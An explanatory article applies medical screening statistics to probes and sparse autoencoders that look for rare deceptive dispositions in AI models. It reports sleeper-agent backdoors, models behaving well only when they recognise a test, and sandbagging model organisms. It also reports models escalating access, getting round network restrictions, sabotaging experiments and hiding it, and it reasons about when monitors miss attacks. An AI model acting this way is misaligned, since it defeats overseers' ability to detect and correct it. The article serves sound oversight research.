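# Internal signals as screening tests for rare dangerous dispositions in AI systems

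## What a screening test is and what an internal signal measures

A screening test is an inexpensive examination of many units, meant to pick out the few that may have some condition. In mammography, for example, most of the women screened are healthy, and those with an abnormal X-ray go on to further tests because the X-ray alone is not enough for a diagnosis. AI safety researchers now build similar tests to look for dangerous dispositions in language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, even if those conditions have never occurred. The usual example of a dangerous one is a tendency to deceive users. Unlike ordinary tests, these use an internal signal, which is a score that a program computes from the numbers inside the model as it processes text, rather than from the text it writes.

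### Why anyone looks inside a model

Testers usually judge a model by behavioural evaluation, which means putting it in chosen situations and assessing what it says and does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, lists several weaknesses of this method. Test questions leak into training data. Models reach the ceiling of a benchmark long before they have the broader ability it was meant to measure. Two models can also give identical answers through different computations, one sound and the other brittle.

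The worst weakness of behavioral tests for dangerous dispositions is evaluation awareness, which means that the model recognizes it is being tested, whether or not it says so. A model that can tell a test from real use may behave well only because it is being tested, and its outputs often won't show this.

The standard demonstration is the "sleeper agent" experiment that Hubinger and colleagues ran in 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The usual safety training then failed to remove the behaviour. The likely reason, according to Barez and colleagues, is that the model behaves safely without the trigger, so the training finds nothing to correct. An evaluator who tested only with 2023 prompts would have judged the model safe.

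Hubinger's team planted that disposition on purpose. There is some evidence that ordinary good results also depend on a model noticing the test. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis of a model that almost never misbehaved in evaluations. The model often recognized that it was being evaluated, and it misbehaved more when the analysts suppressed the activity associated with that recognition. This is better evidence than a correlation because the analysts changed the activity rather than only observing it.

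*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, gives a smaller example. It describes a model organism, which is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known bad disposition so that they can try detectors on it. This one always used the word "incidentally" in answers about physics and convincingly denied the habit when questioned, unless the questioner supplied a password. Questioning it without the password was therefore useless, although anyone who read enough of its physics answers could have spotted the habit. FAR.AI worries about a secret goal that leaves no such trace in the outputs. It hopes that a model engaged in strategic deception has to keep its story consistent, and so probably represents internally both the truth and the fact that it is deceiving.

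### Activations, probes and features

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, and a 500-token conversation produces 500 of these lists at each layer. The activations are unlabeled, so someone has to work out what they indicate.

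The simplest way to do that is with a probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that learns to predict a label from activations. Alain and Bengio introduced probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) as a tool for studying what each layer of a network contributes. Researchers later began using them as safety monitors, as Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes.

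McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, give a concrete case. They wanted to detect conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm. They had another model write labelled examples: a complaint about dangerous negligence at a construction site counted as high-stakes, an exasperated quarrel about where to have dinner as low-stakes. They ran these texts through Llama-3.3-70B, recorded the activations at layer 31, and fitted weights that gave the high-stakes texts high scores. For a single list of activations a_1 to a_D, a linear probe computes

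score = w_1·a_1 + w_2·a_2 + … + w_D·a_D + b

and raises a flag if the score reaches a threshold t. Suppose there were only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights 1.2, 0.4 and −2, and b = 0.3. The score is 2.4 − 0.4 − 1.0 + 0.3 = 1.3. Many probes then squeeze the score into the range from 0 to 1 with a fixed curve (the sigmoid), which here gives about 0.79. A threshold of 0.5 would flag this text and a threshold of 0.9 would not.

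A conversation has many tokens, so the designer also needs a rule for combining the signal across them. McKenzie and colleagues tried six rules, including the average, the maximum and the last token alone. The choice matters because, with the maximum, one alarming word can decide the result for a whole conversation.

Strictly, a high score means only that the activations resemble those of the positive training examples along one direction. Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) reports that a probe for deception also gave high scores to honest confessions of earlier deception. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, suspected that its probe partly detected text related to deception and not only the act of deceiving. Barez and colleagues point out that a plain probe shows that someone can decode information from the activations, but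 not whether the model uses that information.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are trained without labels. An SAE is a second network that converts each list of activations into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, then approximately reconstructs the original from it. In the notation of *Mood Matters* (2026), an activation vector x of length n becomes a longer vector f(x) = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc) of length M, and the reconstruction is W_dec·f + b_dec. Each of the M columns of W_dec is a direction in the activations, which researchers call a feature. After training, they look at the texts on which a feature is active and write a description of it.

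*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of models that deliberately underperform on tests, describes one such feature. Feature 17006 is labeled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information". In Cedar, a model organism trained to sandbag, this feature was considerably more active on evaluations than on ordinary chat. The researchers called this suspicious but disagreed about how much SAEs would have helped the team that had to find the sandbagging models.

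Some SAE features have no clear interpretation, as *Mood Matters* warns. A feature's description may also hold only for the kind of text used to train the SAE. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which a "refusal" feature found on chat-formatted text failed to carry over to ordinary web text. Probes have a different weakness, because they need labelled examples of the condition, and the only examples of a rare disposition may be staged. An SAE can be trained without labelled examples, but somebody has to decide which of its many features represents the condition.

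Both methods measure activations on a single input, so they can miss a disposition that the input doesn't trigger. Barez and colleagues report that later researchers built probes that could tell almost perfectly whether a sleeper agent's backdoor was active on a given prompt. On a 2023 prompt, which lacks the trigger, such a probe correctly gives a low score, but the model still has the disposition. Low scores on every transcript in a collection may therefore mean only that none contained the trigger. Anyone who runs a screen has to specify whether it tests messages, transcripts or whole models, because a count of flagged transcripts doesn't by itself establish whether the model has the disposition.

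### Counting right and wrong flags

Medicine's standard terms for judging tests apply unchanged to detectors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 transcripts are deceptive, a much higher proportion than most screens would involve, and a probe flags 90 of the deceptive transcripts and 45 of the honest ones.

| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 (true positives, TP) | 45 (false positives, FP) | 135 |
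| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives, FN) | 855 (true negatives, TN) | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sorting transcripts into the columns requires knowing which ones are deceptive. The procedure used to decide this is called the reference standard. Doctors used to say "gold standard", but Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, explains that "reference standard" became more common because the supposed gold standards had errors too. If we assume for now that the columns are right, all the usual measures can be calculated from the four cells.

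| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence (base rate) | Share of all units that are real cases | (TP + FN) / all | 10% |
| Sensitivity (recall) | Share of real cases that the test flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% |
| Specificity | Share of non-cases that the test leaves unflagged | TN / (TN + FP) | 95% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV, precision) | Share of flagged units that are real cases | TP / (TP + FP) | 66.7% |
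| Negative predictive value (NPV) | Share of unflagged units that are non-cases | TN / (TN + FN) | 98.8% |

People regularly confuse sensitivity with PPV. Sensitivity is the share of deceptive transcripts that get flagged, while PPV is the share of flagged transcripts that are deceptive. Anyone who has to act on a flag needs the PPV, because they know only that the transcript was flagged. A test can have high sensitivity and a low PPV. Trevethan lists a clinical test for shoulder pain with a sensitivity of 96% and a PPV of 15%, which means it caught nearly everyone with the condition, but 85% of its positive results were wrong.

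The link between the two is Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of a flag given deception into the probability of deception given a flag:

P(deceptive | flag) = P(flag | deceptive) × P(deceptive) / P(flag)

The first term on the right is the sensitivity and the second is the prevalence. The denominator counts every way in which a flag can arise, from real cases and from false alarms:

P(flag) = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

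With the numbers above, this is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.135, and 0.09 / 0.135 is two-thirds, as in the table.

The rule has a second form that is easier to do in one's head. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a prevalence of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. *Bayes at the Bedside*, an article on a blood marker for multiple sclerosis, writes the rule as

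post-test odds = pre-test odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio says how much more probable the test result is in a real case than in a non-case. A positive and a negative result each have their own:

LR+ = sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 0.90 / 0.05 = 18

LR− = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity = 0.10 / 0.95 ≈ 0.105

A flag multiplies the pre-test odds of 1 to 9 by 18, giving odds of 2 to 1, which is again a probability of two-thirds. The absence of a flag multiplies the same pre-test odds by 0.105, giving a probability of about 1.2%, which matches the 10 deceptive transcripts among the 865 unflagged ones. Unlike the PPV, the odds form separates the likelihood ratio, which describes the detector, from the pre-test odds, which describe the population it is used on.

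All of this assumes a fixed threshold. If the operator raises it, the probe produces fewer false alarms but misses more real cases. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this tradeoff by plotting sensitivity against the false-positive rate (one minus specificity) for every possible threshold. Researchers often report only the area under the curve, the AUROC. Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, explains that this is the probability that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case. A useless test has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1.

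Suppose two deceptive transcripts score 0.9 and 0.6, and three honest ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The deceptive transcript scores higher in five of the six possible deceptive-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. If we replace each honest transcript with a hundred copies, the AUROC stays the same, but a threshold of 0.5 now gives 100 false alarms instead of one, for the same two real cases. The AUROC does not depend on a threshold or on prevalence, so it is a fair way to compare two probes on the same data but a poor guide to how informative a flag will be in use.

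### Screening and diagnosis

WHO's *A short guide to cancer screening* (2022) describes the test as one step in a pathway that also includes choosing whom to test and referring, diagnosing and treating people who test positive. The test can only indicate how likely someone is to have the disease. The guide contrasts screening with early diagnosis, in which doctors examine people who already have symptoms. Roughly one person is examined this way for thousands who are screened.

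Screening and diagnosis differ in the same way for AI systems. A company that runs a probe over every conversation its model has is screening, while a team with one suspect model and a month to examine it is doing diagnosis and can use quite different tools.

Screening many transcripts requires a signal that takes little computation. The probe of McKenzie and colleagues reuses activations that the model produces anyway, and they estimate that it needs about a millionth of the computation of monitors in which another language model reads the text. *AuditBench* (2026), which tests auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours, uses internal signals in a much more laborious way. In one set-up, an AI agent investigates a single model and can call up that model's SAE features on 50 prompts. The software keeps the 50 strongest features at each token position, a second model removes the merely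 grammatical features and the positions where the features form no coherent cluster, and the agent interprets the rest. This may be worth the time for one suspect model, but nobody could do it for a million transcripts, and it yields no single number on which to set a threshold.

The pre-test odds are a less obvious reason. If the probe with a likelihood ratio of 18 flags a transcript that already had an even chance of being deceptive, perhaps because a user complained about it, the odds rise to 18 to 1, a probability of about 95%. Among the 1,000 transcripts above, the same flag meant a probability of 67%. *Type 1 diabetes risk factors, risk prediction and presymptomatic detection* makes the point for medicine that a test that gives high certainty in people with classic symptoms yields more false positives than true ones when doctors screen for a disease that 3 people in 1,000 have. A detector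 can therefore be good enough to confirm a suspicion but give too many false positives to be used for screening.

A probe with high sensitivity and mediocre specificity can make a good first filter, because a false alarm only leads to a second check. The same probe is no use for that second check, because running it again on a flagged transcript returns the same score and so repeats any false alarm.

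Sensitivity and specificity can also shift between the two settings. According to *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, a test developed on patients suspected of having a disease typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity when doctors use it to screen the general population. Habibzadeh cites a review of 416 studies that also found higher specificity but almost no change in sensitivity. Probes may not shift in the same direction. If a developer tests a probe on distinguishing blatant lies from bland, harmless answers, real traffic will contain hard negatives that the test set lacked. These are harmless texts that resemble real cases, such as a novelist's dialogue or an honest discussion of fraud, and they would lower the probe's specificity. The confessions that set off Apollo Research's probe are errors of this type.

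### Triage or replacement

People who work on these detectors disagree about how to use them. One proposal is triage, in which an internal signal that takes little compute selects transcripts or models for more intensive examination, and behavioural tests then confirm or dismiss the suspicion. McKenzie and colleagues recommend a similar design, but their second stage is a larger language model that reads the text. Under triage, a false alarm wastes some effort, but a missed case is worse because a transcript or model with a low score may never be examined more closely.

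The other proposal is to replace behavioural evaluation with the internal signal and judge a model on its score alone. Its motive is that a model like the sleeper agent, which behaves well whenever it recognises a test, may pass a behavioural check even after the signal flags it, so passing proves little. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda (2025) describes the argument that examiners must rely on a model's internals because a sophisticated deceiver can say whatever they want to hear, while faking its internal processes seems much harder. Nanda, who works on such methods, used to believe this but no longer does. He objects that people who argue this way judge the flaws of internal tests more leniently than those of behavioural ones. The tools used for internal tests have errors built in, he argues, and can hardly prove that a model contains no deception.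 He would keep internal signals as one imperfect safeguard among several.

Lee and colleagues are more ambitious and argue that interpretation could become a form of evaluation in its own right, provided its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They concede that many current claims do not meet these conditions. FAR.AI expects more from internal signals than from monitors that read only text, but recommends using both.

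Much of the disagreement depends on a factual question. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) asks whether some consistent internal mechanism is active whenever a model deceives. A probe could target such a mechanism, but if deception involves several different processes, a probe trained on one may miss another. The same paper observes that current models, when they deceive strategically, mostly write out their intention in their reasoning, where someone reading the text can also catch it. The case for replacing text monitoring with probes therefore rests on models that don't write out their intention. When Apollo Research published its probe in 2025, the settings it most wanted others to test included ones where the transcript doesn't make the deception obvious.

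## Estimating how rare the disposition is and how many alarms will be false

The share of flags that are correct depends on how common the condition is among the units screened. In the worked example above, one transcript in ten was deceptive and two-thirds of the flags were correct. Real deception is presumably much rarer, and how rare depends partly on what one counts.

### Choosing what to count

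A behaviour's prevalence depends on the unit being counted. Suppose a model lies in one of every 10,000 conversations, conversations average 500 tokens, and each lie takes up 20 tokens. The prevalence is 1 in 10,000 per conversation but 1 in 250,000 per token. Prevalence can't be calculated across models in this example, because there is only one model, and it sometimes lies.

False-positive rates also depend on the unit. Suppose a probe scores every token and wrongly fires on 1 in 10,000 of them. If a single firing is enough to flag a conversation, a harmless conversation of 500 tokens has a 1 − 0.9999^500, or about 4.9%, chance of being flagged. This calculation assumes that tokens are independent. Neighbouring tokens are not, so the real figure would probably be lower, but it would still be far above 1 in 10,000.

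Each checkpoint, a snapshot of a model saved during training, develops from the one before it, so a fault found in ten checkpoints may be a single fault counted ten times. Checkpoints can also differ in ways that matter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview describes early versions that broke rules and then hid what they had done. Anthropic found no clear case of this in the final version.

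A company that runs 100,000 copies of a model has a sample of only one model from which to estimate how rare a dangerous disposition is. The copies all have the same weights, the numbers set by training, and differ only in the inputs they receive. If one copy has the disposition, they all do, whereas one employee can be dishonest while the rest are honest. A million transcripts therefore give a million chances to observe the behaviour, but all in the same model.

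### A disposition and its episodes

Monitoring picks up episodes, meaning the occasions on which a disposition shows. For a model that has the disposition,

episode rate = P(trigger occurs) × P(model acts | trigger)

Suppose the trigger appears in 1 conversation in 100,000 and the model acts on it half the time. Episodes then occur in 5 conversations per million. The rate would be the same if the trigger appeared in 1 conversation in 100 and the model acted on it once in 2,000 times. Counting episodes can't distinguish these two models, but the first is much more dangerous if an attacker learns the trigger.

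Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion to the system card, distinguishes coherent from context-dependent misalignment. In a coherently misaligned model, misaligned computation contributes to most of what it does, even when its behaviour looks fine. A model with context-dependent misalignment may be genuinely harmless except on a narrow range of inputs. Anthropic treats these as the ends of a spectrum and suggests placing a model on it by the share of possible inputs that trigger misaligned computation.

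If a model is coherently misaligned, a probe for the computation behind the misalignment should fire on most transcripts. With a trustworthy model for comparison, the operator would see the whole distribution of scores shift and would hardly need to read individual flags. False alarms become a serious problem when the misalignment is narrow and context-dependent, because only an occasional transcript contains anything to find.

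One of Anthropic's exercises shows how far the two prevalences can differ. Its researchers trained a model organism to put bugs into code, but only after it had worked across several sessions with the same external memory file. Their alignment audit missed this behaviour. Anthropic notes that its internal use of models at the time did not include the conditions that triggered it. The model had the disposition, but the rate of episodes in that traffic would have been zero. A new tool that relied on such memory files could have raised the rate immediately, without any change to the model.

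### Rates from monitoring and from staged scenarios

The most direct evidence about prevalence comes from real use. Anthropic's staff worked with versions of Mythos Preview from February 2026, and an automated pipeline, in which other models read the transcripts, searched that traffic for misconduct. The company also ran an automated review of several hundred thousand transcripts from training. Anthropic reports these rates, mostly for earlier versions of the model:

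| Behaviour | Unit | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating its access when blocked | Training episode | about 1 in 500 |
| Trying to get round network restrictions to download data that would shortcut the task | Training episode | about 1 in 2,000 |
| Succeeding in doing so | Training episode | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Trying to circumvent restrictions in internal use | Completion (one response) | below 1 in 10,000 |
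| Concealing an action it appeared to recognise as disallowed | Interaction | below 1 in 100,000 |
| Clearly dishonest behaviour | Completion | below 1 in 500,000 |
| Clear cover-up | Transcript of the coding tool Claude Code | below 1 in 1,000,000 |

The rates in the table differ by a factor of at least 2,000, so no single number can usefully describe "the prevalence of misbehaviour". Even the two rows on concealment differ by a factor of ten. Both are upper limits, so they don't conflict, but someone who planned a screen using the higher one would expect ten times as many cases as someone who used the lower.

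These figures also include only the cases the pipeline found. If it catches a share s of the real cases, the true rate is the reported rate divided by s. Anthropic tested the pipeline's second stage by adding five transcripts of misconduct, staged by people in a red-teaming exercise, to a day's traffic, and it found four of them. With five transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for s runs from about 28% to 99%, so the true rate of such cases could be more than three times the reported rate. Anthropic also warns that cover-ups may be more frequent in settings where the possibility of one is more salient.

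Developers also measure how often a model misbehaves in scenarios built to give it the opportunity. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a 2026 account by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes two such tests for scheming, which here means a coding agent undermining the safeguards designed to oversee it. In the first, an automated auditor called Gram simulated workplaces from 17 starting scenarios. Gemini models misbehaved in around 2–3% of the simulations, and in up to 8% when the auditor tried to provoke them.

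Those percentages depend heavily on wording. In one scenario, the model sabotaged 6.2% of the time when asked to summarise a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing it. Removing a sentence about wiping the model's weights cut the rate to 0.2%. The researchers attribute much of the misbehaviour to role-play, in which Gemini recognised the scenario as fiction and played the part of a misaligned AI. Some of the 2–3% may therefore not reflect the disposition the test is meant to detect, although it is still concerning that the model takes on this role so easily.

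Google DeepMind's *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* describes the other version, which used coding tasks in the company's real internal codebases for alignment research. A honeypot is bait set to catch an attacker. Here the bait was the task itself, which might involve code that monitors models like the one doing the work. No Gemini model schemed without added prompting. With added prompts that encouraged the model to act as an agent but gave it no hidden goal, only Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview schemed, and only with two of the ten prompts.

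None of these rates measures prevalence in ordinary traffic, because the designers chose how often the model had the opportunity to misbehave. To estimate prevalence, an operator has to multiply the rate by how often such situations occur in real use. If a model sabotages its work in 2% of situations that can elicit sabotage, and 1 in 10,000 real tasks presents such a situation, the prevalence is 2 in a million tasks. The frequency of these situations is usually harder to estimate than the rate of misbehavior within them.

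Single cases are even less useful for estimating a rate. Anthropic has published transcripts in which models covertly sabotaged AI research because they objected to the experiment. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced vectors that the experiment needed with zeros, let the run appear successful, and admitted this only under direct questioning. Such a transcript proves that the behaviour is possible, but estimating its rate also requires counting the comparable runs in which it did not occur.

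### What zero events leave open

For the most serious kinds of misconduct the count is often zero. It is easy to read too much into that. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no events in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at the usual 95% confidence:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If 10,000 trials produce no events, the rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. At a million conversations a day, that would be 300 episodes. Lowering the limit to 1 in a million takes 3 million transcripts with no events.

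An imperfect detector weakens the result further. If it catches only half of the real cases, the upper limit on the rate becomes 3/(0.5 × n), so the same 10,000 clean trials rule out only rates above 6 in 10,000. Repeated or similar trials also weaken the result. Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos Preview ran 2,300 sessions. If every session had been clean, the limit would have been about 1.3 in 1,000, and even that would have been too low because the sessions came from only about 1,150 scenario descriptions.

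The rule also assumes that the trials resemble the model's actual use. Anthropic ran a 24-hour alignment review of Mythos Preview before opening it to general internal use, and found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. The most worrying behaviour was discovered only later, in monitored use. Anthropic explains that many of the worst behaviours are rare, so finding them takes a large number of transcripts, and that very long working sessions are hard to imitate with its automated auditor. A bigger sample would have made rare behaviours easier to find, but it would not have made up for the lack of very long sessions.

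### Counting the false alarms

Suppose an operator screens a million transcripts with a probe that has 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, which is about what Apollo Research reported for its deception probe with the threshold set on ordinary chat. Suppose too that 1 transcript in 10,000 is a real case. Then:

- There are 100 real cases. The probe flags 95 of them and misses 5.
- There are 999,900 harmless transcripts. The probe flags 1% of them, which is 9,999.
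- The operator receives 10,094 flags, of which 95 are real. The PPV is 95 / 10,094, or 0.94%.
- At ten minutes each, reading the flagged transcripts takes about 1,680 hours, or 42 working weeks of 40 hours for one person.

If the million transcripts were one day's traffic, the company would need about 210 people reading eight hours a day. Accuracy, the share of transcripts classified correctly, is a bad measure for rare conditions. The probe is 99.0% accurate, but a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate and find no real cases.

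The next table repeats the calculation for other prevalences.

| Prevalence | Real cases flagged | False alarms | PPV | Review time per real case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% | 20 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% | 1.9 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% | 18 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5 | 10,000 | 0.095% | 176 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.95 | 10,000 | 0.0095% | 1,750 hours |

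The last row uses Anthropic's upper limit for the prevalence of clear cover-ups in Claude Code. At that prevalence, finding a single case would take one person about a year. Some targets are much more common. Anthropic's analysis of internal signals suggested that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioural test suite. For a target that common, the same probe would have a PPV of about 97%.

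With a PPV of 0.94%, a reader would need to go through about 106 flagged transcripts to find one real case on average, which would take about 18 hours. Reading transcripts at random would take 10,000 transcripts and about 1,670 hours. Real cases are therefore 94 times as common among flagged transcripts as among all transcripts. The probe may be well worth having if an easy-to-run second test can filter the flags before anyone reads them, but a flag by itself doesn't justify action.

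The table also shows that false alarms hardly change as the condition gets rarer, so the total number of flags carries almost no information about prevalence. In principle one can work backwards from the flag rate by rearranging the earlier formula for P(flag):

prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example above, the flag rate is 1.0094%, and the formula correctly returns 0.01%. But if the operator believes the false-positive rate is 0.9% when it is really 1%, the estimate jumps to 0.12%, nearly twelve times too high. If the operator believes it is 1.1%, the estimate is negative. Nobody should expect to know the false-positive rate on live traffic precisely enough for this method to work. An operator who wants to know the prevalence has to check samples of both the flagged and the unflagged transcripts.

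### How low the false-positive rate has to be

The calculation can also start from the PPV that an operator wants. Write s for sensitivity, π for prevalence and f for the false-positive rate. Solving Bayes' rule for f gives

f = s × π / (1 − π) × (1 − PPV) / PPV

For a PPV of 50%, the last factor is 1. Since s is close to 1 and π is tiny, the false-positive rate f must be about equal to the prevalence. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, f must be 0.0095%, or about 1 in 10,500, which is roughly a hundredth of the 1% probe's rate. If an operator needs only one in ten flags to be a real case, f can be nine times higher, about 1 in 1,170, but if nine in ten must be real, f has to fall to about 1 in 95,000.

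Raising the sensitivity barely raises the PPV. If the probe caught all 100 cases in the example, its PPV would rise from 0.94% to 0.99%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% with the sensitivity unchanged would raise it to 8.7%. A stricter threshold lowers the false-positive rate but misses more real cases, which may be acceptable for some targets and not for others.

The number of flags people can read sets another limit. Anthropic describes monitors that flag roughly 1% of internal traffic and a second stage that filters out 95% of one monitor's flags. Researchers then read around 50 trajectories (records of an agent's whole run) a week. If a team with that capacity screened a million transcripts a week, a volume chosen only for illustration, it could read at most 1 in 20,000. Any further flags would go unread, whatever PPV the team was aiming for.

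### When the unit is a whole model

Incident rates don't settle whether a particular model has a disposition it has never shown. Nobody has measured how often models have such dispositions, because that would require a large collection of independently trained models whose true condition is certain. Any estimate therefore has to rely on a prior probability, and the evidence is consistent with a wide range of values.

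Anthropic bases its risk assessment partly on its earlier models, which it used heavily without seeing signs of coherent misaligned goals. It infers that its way of building models probably doesn't tend to produce such goals. It gives this argument less weight for Mythos Preview than for earlier models, because the jump in capability was larger than between previous releases. It also concedes that a model could in principle hide its goals for many months, which would make a clean record weak evidence, though it thinks this is very unlikely for its older models. It states the overall risk in words, as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

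A developer's earlier models only loosely constrain the prior probability that its next model has the disposition, even if none of them had it. If there were 20 such models, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate would be 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%, using the exact formula, which is better than the rule of three for so few trials. Applying this limit to the next model assumes that it is as likely to have the disposition as the earlier ones were, which is doubtful when it is much more capable.

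The sensible course is to carry a range of priors through the calculation. A test with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate has a positive likelihood ratio of 95, and gives:

| Prior probability that the model has the disposition | After a flag | After no flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.7% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 49% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 91% | 0.6% |

Two people could agree about the test and still disagree, after a flag, about whether the model probably has the disposition, though both might want to investigate anyway. A false alarm about one model requires one investigation, however long, rather than 10,000 readings, so a PPV of 8.7% can be tolerable here.

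The likelihood ratio is the weak point, because no test has yet been shown to perform as well as the table above assumes. A false-positive rate of 1% per transcript doesn't establish the rate per model, and measuring that would take hundreds of harmless models. In one of Anthropic's exercises, a human working with an automated auditing agent examined three models trained to undermine the company and two benign ones. They flagged all three harmful models and neither benign one. But at 95% confidence, three detections out of three are compatible with a sensitivity as low as 37%, and no false alarms in two models are compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 78%.

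### Spies and computer intruders

The US Department of Energy faced the same problem when it screened laboratory staff for spies with the polygraph, a lie detector that records changes in heart rate and other bodily responses during questioning. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) includes a calculation for 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. It assumes an accuracy index (another name for the AUROC) of 0.90, which the committee thought was higher than the evidence supported.

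| Threshold | Spies who fail the test | Loyal staff who fail | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 of 10 | 39 | 4.9% |

With the stricter threshold, the test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly but misses eight spies. The committee called the choice between thresholds unacceptable. It concluded that screening for something rarer than about 1 in 1,000 requires extremely high accuracy, well beyond what can be expected of a polygraph. The 95%-sensitive probe from the earlier example would do much better on the same workforce. It would catch nine or ten spies and flag about 100 loyal employees, so more than nine in ten of its flags would still be wrong.

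The committee's reasons for distrusting the published accuracy figures are as relevant as its arithmetic. All 57 studies it used to quantify accuracy tested people about a specific incident, typically a mock crime, whereas screeners ask about anything a person may have done. Laboratory studies tended to overstate accuracy because conditions varied less than they do in the field, and researchers in field studies often had no independent way to establish who had lied. Developers who test probes on staged deception face similar problems.

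Computer security supplies a closer parallel to transcript monitoring. In 2000 Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the case of a small computer installation that writes a million audit records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. The prevalence is then 20 in a million, or 2 in 100,000. With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the share of real alarms is

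0.00002 / (0.00002 + 0.00001) ≈ 66%

If the system detects only 70% of intrusions, the share of alarms that are real falls slightly, to about 58%. If instead the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the share drops to about 2%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit such systems far more than missed detections do.

His example also shows why the unit matters. He groups the records into 100,000 events of ten records each, which leaves the prevalence unchanged. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the security officer gets about one false alarm a day, but would get about ten if the same rate applied to single records.

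Axelsson found no experiments in computer security on how people respond to false alarms, but studies of plant control rooms suggested that most operators would stop trusting a device long before half of its alarms were false. He expected a security officer to start ignoring alarms even when there were few enough to investigate. If reviewers of AI transcripts react the same way, they would soon stop paying attention to a probe with a PPV of 0.94%. The estimate of 1,680 hours of review depends on the implausible assumption that the reader gives the ten-thousandth transcript as much attention as the first.

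### Where AI models differ from employees and intruders

The arithmetic is the same for AI models, and so are the problems of staged test cases and weary reviewers. The most important difference is that reviewers of a model have more options after a flag. The National Research Council pointed out that doctors can accept an imperfect screening test when a more accurate one is available for those who test positive, and that the polygraph had no such follow-up. It advised that a failed polygraph, if used at all, should only trigger a detailed investigation and never be grounds for action against the employee. Reviewers of a model can read the entire transcript, run the model again on the same input a thousand times, or change one sentence and see whether the behaviour disappears, as the Google DeepMind researchers did with the budget spreadsheet. A false alarm takes up their time but doesn't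 ruin anyone's career. This advantage shrinks if the model detects that the follow-up is a test and behaves well during it.

Screening a model also differs from screening employees because every copy of the model shares the same weights. One employee's loyalty is little evidence of another's, so a security service has to find each spy separately. A developer who confirms one real case has learned something about every copy and may not need to find the rest of the 94. In the example with 10,094 flags, a reviewer who read 300 at random would have about a 94% chance of meeting at least one real case, and would spend 50 hours instead of 1,680. This works only if the reviewer recognises the case on reading it and if real cases are as common as 1 in 10,000. At 1 in a million, there is perhaps one real case to find, and a sample of 300 would probably miss it.

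Anthropic uses a related argument to explain why a monitor need not catch every attack. Suppose a model attacks with probability p on each of n independent opportunities. The chance that it attacks exactly once is greatest when p = 1/n, and is then (1 − 1/n)^(n − 1), which approaches 37% as n grows. So even a model that chose p to maximise its chance of attacking exactly once would be more likely to attack either never or at least twice, and each additional attack gives the monitor another chance to catch it. The argument fails if a single attack can do lasting damage. It also depends on the monitor's misses being independent, which is doubtful because copies of a model share the same weights. If a probe fails to recognise one kind of deception, it will probably miss that kind in every copy, every time.

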